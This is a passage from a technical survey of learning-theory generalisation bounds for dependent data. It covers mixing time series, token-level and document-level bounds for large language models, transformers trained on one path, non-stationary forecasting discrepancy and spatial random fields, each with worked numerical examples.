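Their example closest to a neural network is the system $X_{t+1}=\phi(AX_t)+\text{noise}$, where $\phi$ is a known function applied to each coordinate. They simulated it with 25 coordinates, taking $\phi$ to be a leaky ReLU, which halves negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. They fitted one network layer of this form to a single path and another to independent inputs with the same distribution at each time. The two excess risks approached each other as the series grew, more slowly when the largest eigenvalue of $A$ was 0.99 than when it was 0.9. This effect appears long before the theorem guarantees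 it, since the proved burn-in for the easier setting exceeds $10^{11}$ steps, even without its unknown constant and logarithms.

### Errors that persist

Fresh noise is a stronger condition than realisability. Suppose the forecaster predicts the temperature 24 hours ahead instead of one. The true regression function is still linear, $0.8^{24}z$, so the class still contains it. But the errors of two forecasts made an hour apart share 23 of their 24 noise terms. Repeating the least-squares calculation with these errors gives an excess risk of

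$$\frac1N\cdot\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\approx\frac{4.6}{N},$$

compared with $1/N$ for independent pairs. The same 4,096 temperatures that lost nothing for next-hour forecasts now count as about 900.

Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, cover such cases by returning to blocking, with a different inequality inside the blocks. Suppose $n$ variables with mean zero lie between $-b$ and $b$ and fall into independent blocks of length $k$. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each block's sum, and this range is the same whether the values within a block are independent or identical. It bounds the overall average by

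$$b\sqrt{\frac{2k\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

so the sample counts as $n/k$. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the block sums. If $v$ is that variance divided by $k$, the average is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{v\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4bk\log(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

When the values are independent, $v$ is the variance of one value, and the block length appears only in a term that shrinks like $1/n$. If 18,000 independent values of 1 or −1 are cut into blocks of 77, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.16 at 95% confidence, and Bernstein's gives 0.043, of which 0.017 is due to the block length. With 1.8 million values, the bounds fall to 0.016 and 0.0027, and the block length contributes only 0.0002 of the second.

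Extending this to a whole class is harder. As a rule approaches the best one, the variance term shrinks with the distance between them, but the block-length term depends on the *largest* difference between the two rules and may not shrink. Ziemann and colleagues therefore require that

$$\max_x|g(x)|\le L\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,g(X)^2}\right)^{\eta}$$

for some $L$ and some $\eta$ between 0 and 1. (A more general version limits the tails of $g(X)$ instead of its maximum.) They call such a class weakly sub-Gaussian. Two rules in it that are close on average cannot be far apart anywhere.

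Smooth functions satisfy this condition on a bounded region if the density of the inputs stays between two positive constants. A function with smoothness $s$ that rises to a height $h$ must have a bump at least about $h^{1/s}$ wide, so in $d$ dimensions its root-mean-square size is about $h^{1+d/(2s)}$. Solving for $h$ gives the exponent $\eta=2s/(2s+d)$. With $s=2$ and a root-mean-square difference of 0.01, the largest difference is at most $0.025L$ for one input but $0.6L$ for 32 inputs, so the condition is weak with many inputs.

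The theorem assumes beta-mixing and a class that is either convex or realisable in the ordinary sense, without fresh noise. After a burn-in, a class with $d$ parameters has an excess risk over its best member of at most a constant times

$$V\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n},\qquad V=\sup_g\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^nW_i\,\frac{g(X_i)}{\|g\|}\right),$$

where $W_i$ is the error of the best rule in the class and $\|g\|$ is the root-mean-square size of $g$. (For unbounded data, a slightly higher moment replaces the variance.) *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data* (2023), by the same four authors, had already recovered this noise level for linear rules.

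Ziemann and colleagues describe the rate as nearly free of mixing, because no mixing time multiplies it. The block length affects only the burn-in. But $V$ still includes any correlation between the errors. In the temperature example, $V$ is 0.36 for next-hour forecasts, about 4.6 for forecasts 24 hours ahead and 9 for the constant rule. In all three cases, the bound depends on $\rho$ in the same way as the exact calculation.

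That burn-in is again much longer than the calculation suggests. It is about six million observations for fitting $f_a$ at $\rho=0.8$, with temperatures and noise clipped at three standard deviations and the unknown constant set to 1. For general smooth functions, it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs unless the smoothness grows in proportion.

### Where one point per mixing time is the best one can do

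Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, proved lower bounds, which hold for every possible method. The inputs form a Markov chain, and each target depends only on the current input and independent randomness. The mixing time $\tau$ is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within ¼ of the long-run one in total variation distance, from any starting state. For linear regression with $d$ coefficients, the smallest achievable worst-case excess risk due to noise is, up to constants and logarithms,

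- $\sigma^2d/n$ if the errors are independent of the inputs and of each other;
- $\tau\sigma^2d/n$ if the errors may depend on the inputs in any way.

In the second case, a method that keeps about one observation in every $\tau\log n$ and discards the rest is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The smaller effective sample is therefore a property of the problem, not an artefact of a loose blocking argument.

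In their worst case with one coefficient, the input $x$ is 1 or −1, depending on which side of a slowly turning coin is visible, and the target is always 1. The rules are $f(x)=wx$, with no constant term. Since $x^2=1$, the best $w$ is the long-run average of $x$, and least squares estimates it by the sample average. The chances of turning may differ slightly between the two sides, so the learner cannot assume that the long-run average is zero. Estimating $w$ therefore means estimating the mean of a dependent series. If the coin turns over with probability 0.1 at each step, the excess risk is $9/n$.

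The targets are not random, and the entire error comes from the missing constant term. With that term, the class would contain the true function $f(x)=1$, and least squares would find it as soon as both sides had appeared.

This result differs from Ziemann and Tu's in one assumption, that the error of the best rule has mean zero given the current input and the past. In Bresler and colleagues' setting, this is the same as realisability, because the targets depend on the past only through the current input. Without the assumption, the error depends partly on the input and persists for as long as the input does. The 2024 theorem drops the assumption without contradicting the lower bound, because $V$ is of order $\tau\sigma^2$ in the worst case.

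Even with fresh noise, some chains have an unavoidable burn-in of order $\tau\kappa$. Bresler and colleagues construct a chain with two states, the rarer of which has long-run probability $1/\kappa$. The chance of never visiting the rarer state in $n$ steps is about $(1-c/(\tau\kappa))^n$ for some constant $c$, and until the chain visits it, no method can learn the target there, even without noise.

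The training method also matters. Bresler and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, run once through the data in time order, can lose a factor of $\tau$ even when the errors are independent. Exact least squares avoids this loss. For a Gaussian autoregressive chain, they prove that drawing examples at random from stored stretches of data, as in experience replay, reduces the dependence on $\tau$ to $\sqrt\tau$. The theorem requires more than $10^{18}$ input dimensions, up to a constant, but the method also had a clear advantage in their simulation with ten dimensions.

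### Slow mixing and rich classes

Deb and Mukherjee found another way that dependence can leave the rate unchanged. They bound the expected value of the largest gap between sample average and true average over a class of bounded functions, so the result concerns the generalisation gap and needs no assumption about noise. They assume that the beta coefficients fall like $k^{-\beta}$. They measure the richness of the class by an exponent $\alpha$, where the logarithm of the number of brackets of width $u$ needed to cover the class grows like $u^{-\alpha}$ as $u$ shrinks. A bracket is a pair of functions that encloses members of the class between them. For functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $s$, $\alpha=d/s$.

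When $\beta$ is below 1, the sum of the coefficients may be infinite. The largest gap is then at most of order

$$\begin{cases}n^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}&\text{if }\alpha<(1+\beta)/\beta,\\ n^{-1/\alpha}&\text{if }\alpha>(1+\beta)/\beta.\end{cases}$$

For independent data, it is of order $n^{-1/2}$ if $\alpha<2$ and $n^{-1/\alpha}$ if $\alpha>2$.

If $\beta=0.5$, the threshold is $\alpha=3$. A class with $\alpha=1$ has the rate $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the gap takes eight times as much data instead of four. A class with $\alpha=4$ has the rate $n^{-1/4}$ whether or not the data are dependent.

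A series that keeps each value for a random number of steps shows that the loss for the simpler class is real. If the chance of a value lasting more than $\ell$ steps falls like $\ell^{-1.5}$, the series' beta coefficients fall like $k^{-1/2}$. The longest run of one value among $n$ observations typically lasts about $n^{2/3}$ steps, so it can move the average by about $n^{-1/3}$.

In the richer class, the many functions that differ only in fine detail produce a gap of order $n^{-1/4}$ even on independent data, and this gap is larger than the effect of the long stretches. To capture this, the proof varies the spacing with the level of detail, using about $(nu^\alpha)^{1/(1+\beta)}$ for functions that differ by about $u$. With $\alpha=4$ and 18,000 observations, the spacing is nearly 700 steps for differences of order 1 but one step at $u=n^{-1/4}$, the level that determines the rate.

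The rate that dependence leaves unchanged is already slow. At 18,000 observations, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.086, while the rate that dependence slows, $n^{-1/3}$, is 0.038. For functions of 32 inputs with smoothness 2, $\alpha$ is 16, and dependence leaves the rate unchanged for any $\beta$ above $1/15$, but halving the gap then takes 65,536 times as much data.

This form of robustness does carry over to some regression problems. For least squares over bounded convex functions of more than four inputs, Deb and Mukherjee obtain the i.i.d. rate $n^{-2/d}$ for the squared error, up to logarithms, whenever $\beta$ exceeds $2/(d-2)$ and is not exactly 1. Their theorem for deep networks, however, still pays for slow mixing. It assumes a stronger condition that also limits the correlation between any function of the past and any function of the future. If both kinds of coefficient fall like $k^{-\gamma}$,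 the squared error is of order

$$n^{-2s/(d+2s(1+\gamma)/\gamma)},$$

up to logarithms. With $s=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, this is $n^{-4/13}$ instead of $n^{-4/5}$ for one input and $n^{-1/11}$ instead of $n^{-1/9}$ for 32. The theorem allows errors that persist, so part of the loss may be real, but they prove no matching lower bound.

### What a trained network plausibly satisfies

The noise is closest to fresh when a network forecasts the next value from a long window of past values. If the window contains everything in the past that helps the forecast, the error of the true regression function is fresh by definition. The error is not fresh when the forecast is several steps ahead or leaves out a slowly changing influence, such as the temperature of a nearby sea.

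A network class rarely contains $f_0$ exactly, but $V$ changes gradually with the approximation error, so exact realisability matters less than it may seem. Suppose this error has one hundredth of the variance of the fresh noise, and its persistence multiplies its contribution by nine. Then $V$ exceeds the noise variance by 9% if the error and the noise are uncorrelated over time, and by at most 69% otherwise. The theorem of Ziemann and colleagues does not formally cover this case, because network classes are not convex and least squares can be suboptimal over non-convex classes even with i.i.d. data. They point out that a modified estimator avoids the problem, but practitioners do not train networks that way.

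The conditions that compare average and extreme differences are harder to check. Ziemann and colleagues prove that theirs holds for classes of models whose output changes at a bounded rate with the parameters, provided the parameters are close to an optimal set whenever the error is small. They note that this second property holds fairly generally, but its constants are usually hard to find. Those constants determine the burn-in, so one can rarely tell whether a series of 18,000 observations is long enough for a particular network.

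Ziemann and Tu's fresh-noise argument also gives no useful guarantee for models with enough capacity to fit their noise exactly, even when the noise is fresh. The argument requires only that the trained network's training error be no higher than that of $f_0$, which large networks often achieve. But if the class can fit any noise exactly, it contains a rule with $g(X_t)=2W_t$ at every observation, so $M_n$ is about $4\sigma^2$ and the bound is at least $32\sigma^2$, however long the series is.

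## Proofs for text, transformers and the future of a single series

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, so it learns from a very large dependent sample. It can also memorise long passages, so bounds that cover every setting of its weights are vacuous. Usable bounds depend instead on how far one can compress the trained model. They also depend on whether one example is a document or a token, and this choice determines which risk they bound.

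### Whole documents as examples

The simplest way to handle dependence within a document is to count the whole document as one example. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, take this approach. Their loss is the average number of bits per token that model $h$ needs to encode a document, $-\frac1k\sum_i\log_2 p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})$, where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $x_i$. For $m$ independent documents, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every model at once,

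$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the range of the loss, and $P(h)$ is a prior probability fixed before anyone sees the data. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model $h$ separately, allowing a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$, and adds these probabilities up to a total of at most $\delta$. If the compressed model takes $C(h)$ bits, a suitable prior makes $\log(1/P(h))$ about $0.69\,C(h)$.

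For an error rate, the second term stays below one half only if the file has fewer than about 0.72 bits per document. With eight million documents, the file must be smaller than about 0.7 megabytes, but GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights, takes up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. To make the file small enough, Lotfi and colleagues train only a short vector of numbers. A fixed random projection and a low-rank formula turn this vector into changes to some of the weight matrices, and the other weights keep their initial values. This method gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million weights, but the compressed models write ungrammatical text.

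The bound also needs a loss with a finite range, but the loss in bits has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token almost no probability. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a weight of 0.1 on the guess, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises it by at most 0.15 bits.

Cutting the documents into shorter chunks would give more examples, but chunks from the same document are not independent. Drawing chunks at random from a fixed corpus makes the draws independent, but the bound then covers the loss on the rest of that corpus, not on new text.

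### When the length of a sequence also counts

Sometimes the observations within a sequence also add to the sample size. In *Transformers as Algorithms*, Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023) study in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. They train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on $T$ tasks with one sequence of $n$ examples each. For new sequences from the same tasks, the excess risk over the best model in the class is at most of order $1/\sqrt{nT}$, ignoring capacity and logarithmic factors.

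Their proof reveals the examples one at a time, as in McDiarmid's inequality, and limits how much each can change the expected total loss. It assumes that replacing one of $m$ examples in the input changes the expected loss of the next prediction by at most $K/m$. Over a sequence of $n$ examples, these changes add up to about $K\log n$. The result also covers sequences from dynamical systems such as the AR(1) process, if the noise is bounded and the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at each step. Dependence multiplies $K$ by a factor proportional to $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 5 at $\rho=0.8$.

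Li and colleagues prove that transformers have this stability, with a $K$ that grows exponentially with depth. They regard this growth as tolerable because typical transformers are not very deep. But for the 12-layer architecture in their experiments, with their limit on the attention weights set to 1, $K$ is about 1.3 billion, and the bound then requires about $10^{20}$ examples per unit of capacity. The predictions in their experiments became more stable as the input grew longer, so the real $K$ may be far smaller.

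For *new* tasks, the additional error is of order $1/\sqrt T$, however long the sequences are. A sequence about a randomly chosen task never mixes, because its first and last examples share the same task. In experiments with linear regression in $d$ dimensions, the error on new tasks depended on $T/d^2$ and hardly changed when the number of weights varied by a factor of 64, although the theorem's capacity term grows with the number of weights.

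Documents resemble tasks in that each has its own subject. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, build this into a statistical model of text. The probability of the next token depends on two functions of the last few tokens, one common to all documents and one specific to each. A learner can estimate the common function from the whole corpus but has to infer the specific one from the document itself. Counting which tokens follow each context would be impractical, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens a given pair appears on average once in 2.5 billion positions. Kong and colleagues instead assume that tokens with similar meanings have similar effects, and show that attention can average over what followed similar contexts earlier in the document.

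Their bound covers the risk on new documents, which is the risk most people care about. However, they train and test the model only on the last token of each document. Their text model also keeps the probabilities of any two tokens within a fixed ratio of each other, whereas in real text most tokens are almost impossible at any point.

Length can even matter more than number. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider transformers with limited numerical precision and no information about position. They show that two such transformers which agree on every string up to some length $C$ agree on all strings. A learner that fits $N$ random strings of up to $K$ letters, from an alphabet of $s$ letters, then has an error rate on strings of any greater length of at most

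$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a(K)},\qquad a(K)=P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C\big),$$

where $B$ grows with the number of weights and $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials with success probability $1/s$. With two letters and $C=15$, doubling $K$ from 15 to 30 lowers the bound as much as using about 19,000 times as many strings.

The letters in this theorem are independent and uniformly distributed, although an extension allows some other distributions. The threshold $C$ is also too large for real language models to reach. With 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000, it exceeds $10^{47}$ tokens even if the unspecified constant in its formula is only 1.

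### Single tokens as examples

Counting tokens instead of documents multiplies the sample size by hundreds or thousands. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) does this without any mixing assumption. Let $\ell_i(h)$ be the loss of model $h$ on token $i$, and let $r_i(h)$ be the expected loss if the data source drew that token again after the same preceding text. For a model fixed in advance, the difference $r_i(h)-\ell_i(h)$ has mean zero given the preceding text, as fresh noise would, however strongly the tokens depend on each other.

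Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums of such differences. Sharing out the failure probability according to compressed size, as before, then gives for $m$ tokens

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m r_i(h)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell_i(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The right-hand side has the same form as in the bound for documents, but the left-hand side is the expected loss on redrawn next tokens, averaged over the contexts in the data set. Lotfi and colleagues point out that this is different from the expected loss on new documents.

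The coin on the table shows how far the average of the $r_i$ can be from the stationary risk. Suppose all 4,096 readings are heads, and the model always predicts heads. Its training error is 0. Given any of the recorded contexts, the next reading is tails with probability one in a million, so the average of the $r_i$ is also one in a million and the theorem holds easily, but the stationary risk is one half. The martingale proof needs no mixing assumption because it involves only the recorded contexts.

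For independent documents, one can split the gap between the loss on new documents and the training loss into two parts:

$$L-\hat L=\Big(L-\frac1m\sum_i r_i\Big)+\Big(\frac1m\sum_i r_i-\hat L\Big).$$

The theorem bounds only the second bracket. The first bracket measures how well the contexts in the data set represent new ones, and its sample size is still the number of documents.

The results are nonetheless impressive. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for LLaMA2 models compressed to two bits per weight, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table shows their bounds on how often the model's most likely next token is wrong. The complexity term is calculated from the formula above, and the last column gives the rest of the bound.

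| Model | Bound on error rate | Complexity term | Remainder, roughly the error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 6.4% | 41% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.9% | 8.7% | 39% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% | 20.1% | 38% |

Guessing at random would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The largest model fits the data best but has the weakest guarantee, because its file is ten times the size of the smallest model's. If the data set consisted of documents of 1,000 tokens each, counting documents rather than tokens as samples would multiply the complexity terms by about 32 and make all three bounds vacuous.

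The bounds also reflect more than simple word statistics. GPT-2 small has a bound of 7.6 bits per token, compared with 10.5 for the best Markov chain that Lotfi and colleagues tried and 15.6 for random guessing.

They defend the quantity they bound by noting that most contexts allow many continuations, so memorising the one in the data is not enough to predict a redrawn token. They also estimated this quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens, and found that its correlation with accuracy on other tasks was 97.9% in absolute value. This is weak evidence about performance on new contexts, because the comparison includes only a few models and larger models tend to do better on every measure.

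In some applications, the contexts of interest are the ones in the training data. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known protein sequence and change individual positions. For a model trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues bound the error rate at 19.4%, compared with 96.6% for random guessing.

### Does the bound improve as models grow?

Larger models have worse guarantees in the table, which keeps the data set fixed. In practice, developers train larger models on more text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the ratio of weights to tokens at about 1 to 20, which makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. It bounds the same average of the $r_i$, using an inequality that, like Bernstein's but unlike Hoeffding's, takes the variance of the loss into account.

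The variance would normally depend on the unknown distribution of the text. Finzi and colleagues replace the true expected loss on each token with the loss that the model itself expects, which anyone can calculate before seeing the token. If $\mathcal C$ is the compressed size per token in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) and $V$ is the vocabulary size, the gap is at most about

$$\mathcal C\log V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{(loss added by compression)}.$$

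The factor $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around the model's expectation, and $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ is the penalty for mixing in a uniform guess.

In the worked example, with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which bounds the gap at about 1.8 nats. This is almost as large as the training loss of about 2 nats, but the resulting bound on the loss is still informative because random guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

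Finzi and colleagues found that $\Sigma$ and the loss added by compression both fall as models grow, but these two terms make up less than a tenth of the total. The other two terms fall only if larger models can be compressed to fewer bits per weight, so the claim in the paper's title depends mostly on compression. Finzi and colleagues support the claim by arguing that the information a model absorbs from its data grows more slowly than its number of weights.

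### A transformer trained on one path

Documents offer at least some independence, but a single long series offers none. Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues (2024), in *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees*, prove a bound for transformers trained on one path of a Markov process. They assume that

- the process stays within a bounded region;
- the distributions of two copies started from different states approach each other by a factor $\kappa<1$ at every step, in Wasserstein distance (the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other);
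- the target is a smooth function of the current state or window, $Y_t=f^*(X_t)$, with no noise.

The condition on distributions holds with $\kappa=|\rho|$ for the AR(1) process and with $\kappa=\frac12$ for the process built from halved coin tosses, even though the latter is not alpha-mixing. The assumption that there is no noise is more restrictive, because the next value of a noisy series is not a function of the past.

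The proof avoids random signs. It replaces the class of transformers with the much larger class of all functions whose first $s$ derivatives stay below a constant $C_s$. The largest gap is then at most $C_s$ times a distance between the recorded states and the long-run distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for every transformer in the class is at most a constant times

$$C_s\left(\kappa^t+\mathrm{rate}_s(N)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

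where $N$ is the number of observations and $t\ge N$ is the time of the forecast.

For an input with $D$ numbers, $\mathrm{rate}_s(N)$ is about $N^{-s/D}$ when $s<D/2$ and about $N^{-1/2}$ when $s>D/2$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on $\kappa$. With a window of 32 values and one derivative ($s=1$), the rate is about $N^{-1/32}$, which is still 0.74 at 18,000 observations. The $N^{-1/2}$ rate requires at least 17 derivatives, and the simpler version of $C_s$ contains a factor $(1+a)^{s^4}$, where $a$ bounds the derivatives of the attention layer. If $a=1$ and $s=17$, that factor has more than 25,000 digits.

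The theorem bounds the risk $\mathbb E\,\ell(h(X_t),f^*(X_t))$, averaged over all paths the process might have taken. The paper describes this as a guarantee about the future, but the risk is not conditional on the recorded path. As in the temperature example, the expected loss just after an exceptionally warm hour can be much higher than this average. The term $\kappa^t$ only accounts for a series that has not yet settled into its long-run distribution.

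### Language models as Markov chains

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) observes that a model with a finite context window is itself a Markov chain, whose state is the text in the window. Its theorem about training, however, concerns dependence in the data and uses a Marton coupling, which pairs two versions of a sequence that share a past but differ at step $i$. The mixing matrix $\Gamma$ records the largest probability that the two versions still differ at each later step, and its norm $\|\Gamma\|$ is 1 for independent data.

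In the October 2024 version, the loss is the total variation distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the true ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss exceeds the average loss on the $N$ training contexts by at most

$$2\|\Gamma\|\sqrt{\frac{b\log(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $b$ depends on the vocabulary and the weights. In a variant, $b$ grows exponentially with depth. Unlike the token-level bounds, this one covers new contexts.

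It has serious limitations, though. The proof applies to a model fixed in advance, so it does not cover weights trained on the same data. Nobody can calculate the average loss, because it involves the true probabilities of real text. The dependence on vocabulary and depth is an artefact. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, and using this fact in the same proof gives $\|\Gamma\|\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2N)}$, which does not depend on the model's architecture.

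Dividing the failure probability among compressed files would extend this corrected bound to trained models, but the overlap between windows would make it much looser. Changing one token changes every window that contains it, so with windows of 1,000 tokens $\|\Gamma\|$ is at least about 1,000. For LLaMA2-70B, the complexity term of 0.20 in the table would become at least 200. The resulting bound would cover new contexts, whereas the one in the table covers only tokens redrawn in the old contexts.

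A bound for one fixed model is more useful for in-context learning, because the weights are fixed before the input arrives. Zekri and colleagues gave several language models sequences from random three-state Markov chains. As the input length $n$ grew, the errors of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B in estimating the transition probabilities fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, while those of Llama 2 models deviated from this rate. Their theorem alone does not guarantee the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, because it also contains a term for the model's fit that need not shrink with $n$.

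### Random signs for dependent data

The token-level bounds cover a whole class by counting compressed files. To cover a class with continuous weights, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2015), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, repaired the symmetrisation step for dependent data. They swap an observation only with a second draw made after the same past. Since each swap can change everything that comes later, the examples must be allowed to depend on the earlier signs. The result is the sequential Rademacher complexity,

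$$\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n=\sup_{z}\,\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t f\big(z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big),$$

where $z$ ranges over all trees that choose the next example according to the signs so far. Twice this complexity bounds the expected largest difference, over the class, between the average of the conditional expected losses and the training loss. No mixing is necessary.

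The worst-case tree can make this complexity much larger than the ordinary one. For example, rules that output 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise, have an ordinary Rademacher complexity that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. But a tree can halve the remaining interval at each step, so that some threshold gives 1 at exactly the steps where the sign is positive. The sequential complexity is then about one half for every $n$. Rakhlin and colleagues show that the sequential complexity does shrink for networks with smooth enough units and bounded weights, though their bound again contains products of norms.

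### From past contexts to the next one

Sequential complexity, like the token-level theorem, leads only to an average over recorded contexts. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2015), in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*, add the missing step to the conditional risk. Let $L_t(f)$ be the expected loss of rule $f$ on observation $t$ given everything before it, and let $q_t$ be weights that add up to 1. They define the discrepancy as

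$$\operatorname{disc}(q)=\sup_f\Big(L_{n+1}(f)-\sum_{t=1}^n q_tL_t(f)\Big).$$

With high probability, every rule in the class then satisfies

$$L_{n+1}(f)\le\sum_t q_t\ell_t(f)+\operatorname{disc}(q)+\text{(a term proportional to }\|q\|),$$

where $\ell_t(f)$ is the observed loss, $\|q\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the last term also grows with a sequential measure of capacity. Equal weights give $\|q\|=1/\sqrt n$. The theorem assumes neither stationarity nor mixing, because the discrepancy absorbs whatever those assumptions would have controlled.

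For i.i.d. data the discrepancy is zero, but for a stationary series it need not be. In the temperature example, leaving aside the clipping that a bounded loss requires,

$$\operatorname{disc}(q)=\sup_a\,(0.8-a)^2\Big(z_n^2-\sum_t q_tz_t^2\Big),$$

where $z_t$ now stands for the value from which the rule makes forecast $t$ in the record, and $z_n$ for the latest value. After a temperature of 3, equal weights give a discrepancy of about 26, because the class includes the absurd rule $a=-1$. If the class contained only rules with $a$ between 0.7 and 0.9, it would be 0.08.

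The weights can also reduce it. Among 4,096 hours, about 11 should have temperatures at least three standard deviations from the norm. Putting all the weight on those hours brings the discrepancy to zero but raises $\|q\|$ from 0.016 to 0.30. (Choosing weights after seeing the data adds a further term to the bound.)

The discrepancy contains the unknown future risk, so nobody can calculate it from the record alone. Kuznetsov and Mohri split it at the last $s$ observations. We can estimate from data how much the expected losses in that recent period differ from the weighted past, but we have to assume that the change from the recent period to the next observation is small. If no rule's conditional risk changes by more than $v$ per step, that change is at most $v(s+1)/2$. Estimating the recent losses adds an error of about $1/\sqrt s$, ignoring capacity. At $v=10^{-4}$, the sum of these two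 errors is smallest when $s$ is about 460, where it is about 0.07.

This suits a relationship that drifts slowly, such as a sensor losing its calibration. It works less well for the conditional risk in the temperature example, because at $\rho=0.8$ a warm spell lasts only a few hours. Even the part we can estimate from data is hard to calculate for a deep network, because it requires finding the network whose recent and past losses differ most.

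Abrupt changes are harder still. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* models a series that switches between calm and crisis. Let $\pi$ be the share of crisis periods in the training distribution, and $p$ the probability of a crisis in the next period, given the current state. If a rule has risk $R_0$ in calm periods and $R_1$ in crises, its risk in the next period differs from its training-mix risk by exactly

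$$(p-\pi)(R_1-R_0).$$

Suppose a classifier is wrong 5% of the time in calm periods and 25% of the time in crises. A calm period is followed by a crisis with probability 0.02, and a crisis period is followed by a calm one with probability 0.1. In the long run, one period in six is a crisis, so the stationary error rate is 8.3%. But the expected error rate for the next period is 5.4% if the current period is calm and 23% if it is a crisis.

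On 25 years of world stock indices, the paper's penalty for this mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual gaps between training and later performance. But that calculation used the share of crisis periods in the later data. When the penalty used only the training data, the correlation was no longer significant. The training data could show how crises differ from calm periods, but couldn't be used to predict when the next crisis would come.

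## Proofs for spatial data

Observations indexed by location, such as those from a soil survey, a satellite image or a set of weather stations, are called a random field. Nearby locations resemble each other, as nearby hours do, but locations have no natural past and future, which the fresh-noise arguments require. Suppose a model predicts soil carbon from slope and rainfall. Its errors may come from the unmeasured bedrock, which extends in every direction. One could order the sites row by row, but the errors at earlier sites would help to predict the next error, so the noise would not be fresh.

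### Mixing between regions

For a time series, mixing coefficients measure the dependence between the past and the future. The direct extension to a spatial field measures the dependence between any two regions at least $k$ steps apart. *Non-parametric Regression for Spatially Dependent Data with Wavelets* (Krebs, 2016) defines the alpha and beta coefficients this way, with no limit on the size or shape of the regions. Past and future come close at only one point in time, but two regions of a map can interlock like the teeth of two combs and come close in any number of places.

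This makes the condition much stronger than it looks. *A caution on mixing conditions for random fields* (Bradley, 1989) showed that for stationary fields, obvious versions of phi- and beta-mixing amount to $m$-dependence, meaning that regions more than some fixed distance $m$ apart are exactly independent.

For example, take a Gaussian field in which sites $k$ steps apart have a correlation of only 0.01. Choose 160,000 such pairs, each very far from the others, and put one site from each pair in region A and the other in region B. The average product of the paired values is about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.0025, whereas it would be about 0 if the regions were independent. A cut-off halfway between these two averages tells the cases apart about 98% of the time, so the beta coefficient is at least 0.95, and more pairs bring it as close to 1 as one likes. The alpha coefficient of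 these regions stays below 0.0025 because it compares only one event in each region.

Krebs avoids the problem by assuming that all sites have the same distribution, without assuming stationarity. The theorem covers least squares over linear combinations of $K$ fixed functions, such as wavelets. On a two-dimensional grid of $n$ sites, the estimation error is of order $K\log n/n^{1/4}$ under exponential alpha-mixing and $K(\log n)^4/n$ under exponential beta-mixing. The beta-mixing rate is far better for large $n$. At 10,000 sites, however, with constants set to 1, the two errors are $0.92K$ and $0.72K$, compared with $0.0009K$ for i.i.d. data.

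Another solution is to limit the size of one region. Blocking with single points only requires comparing each point with the points before it, so one region can be a single site.

### What spacing costs in two dimensions

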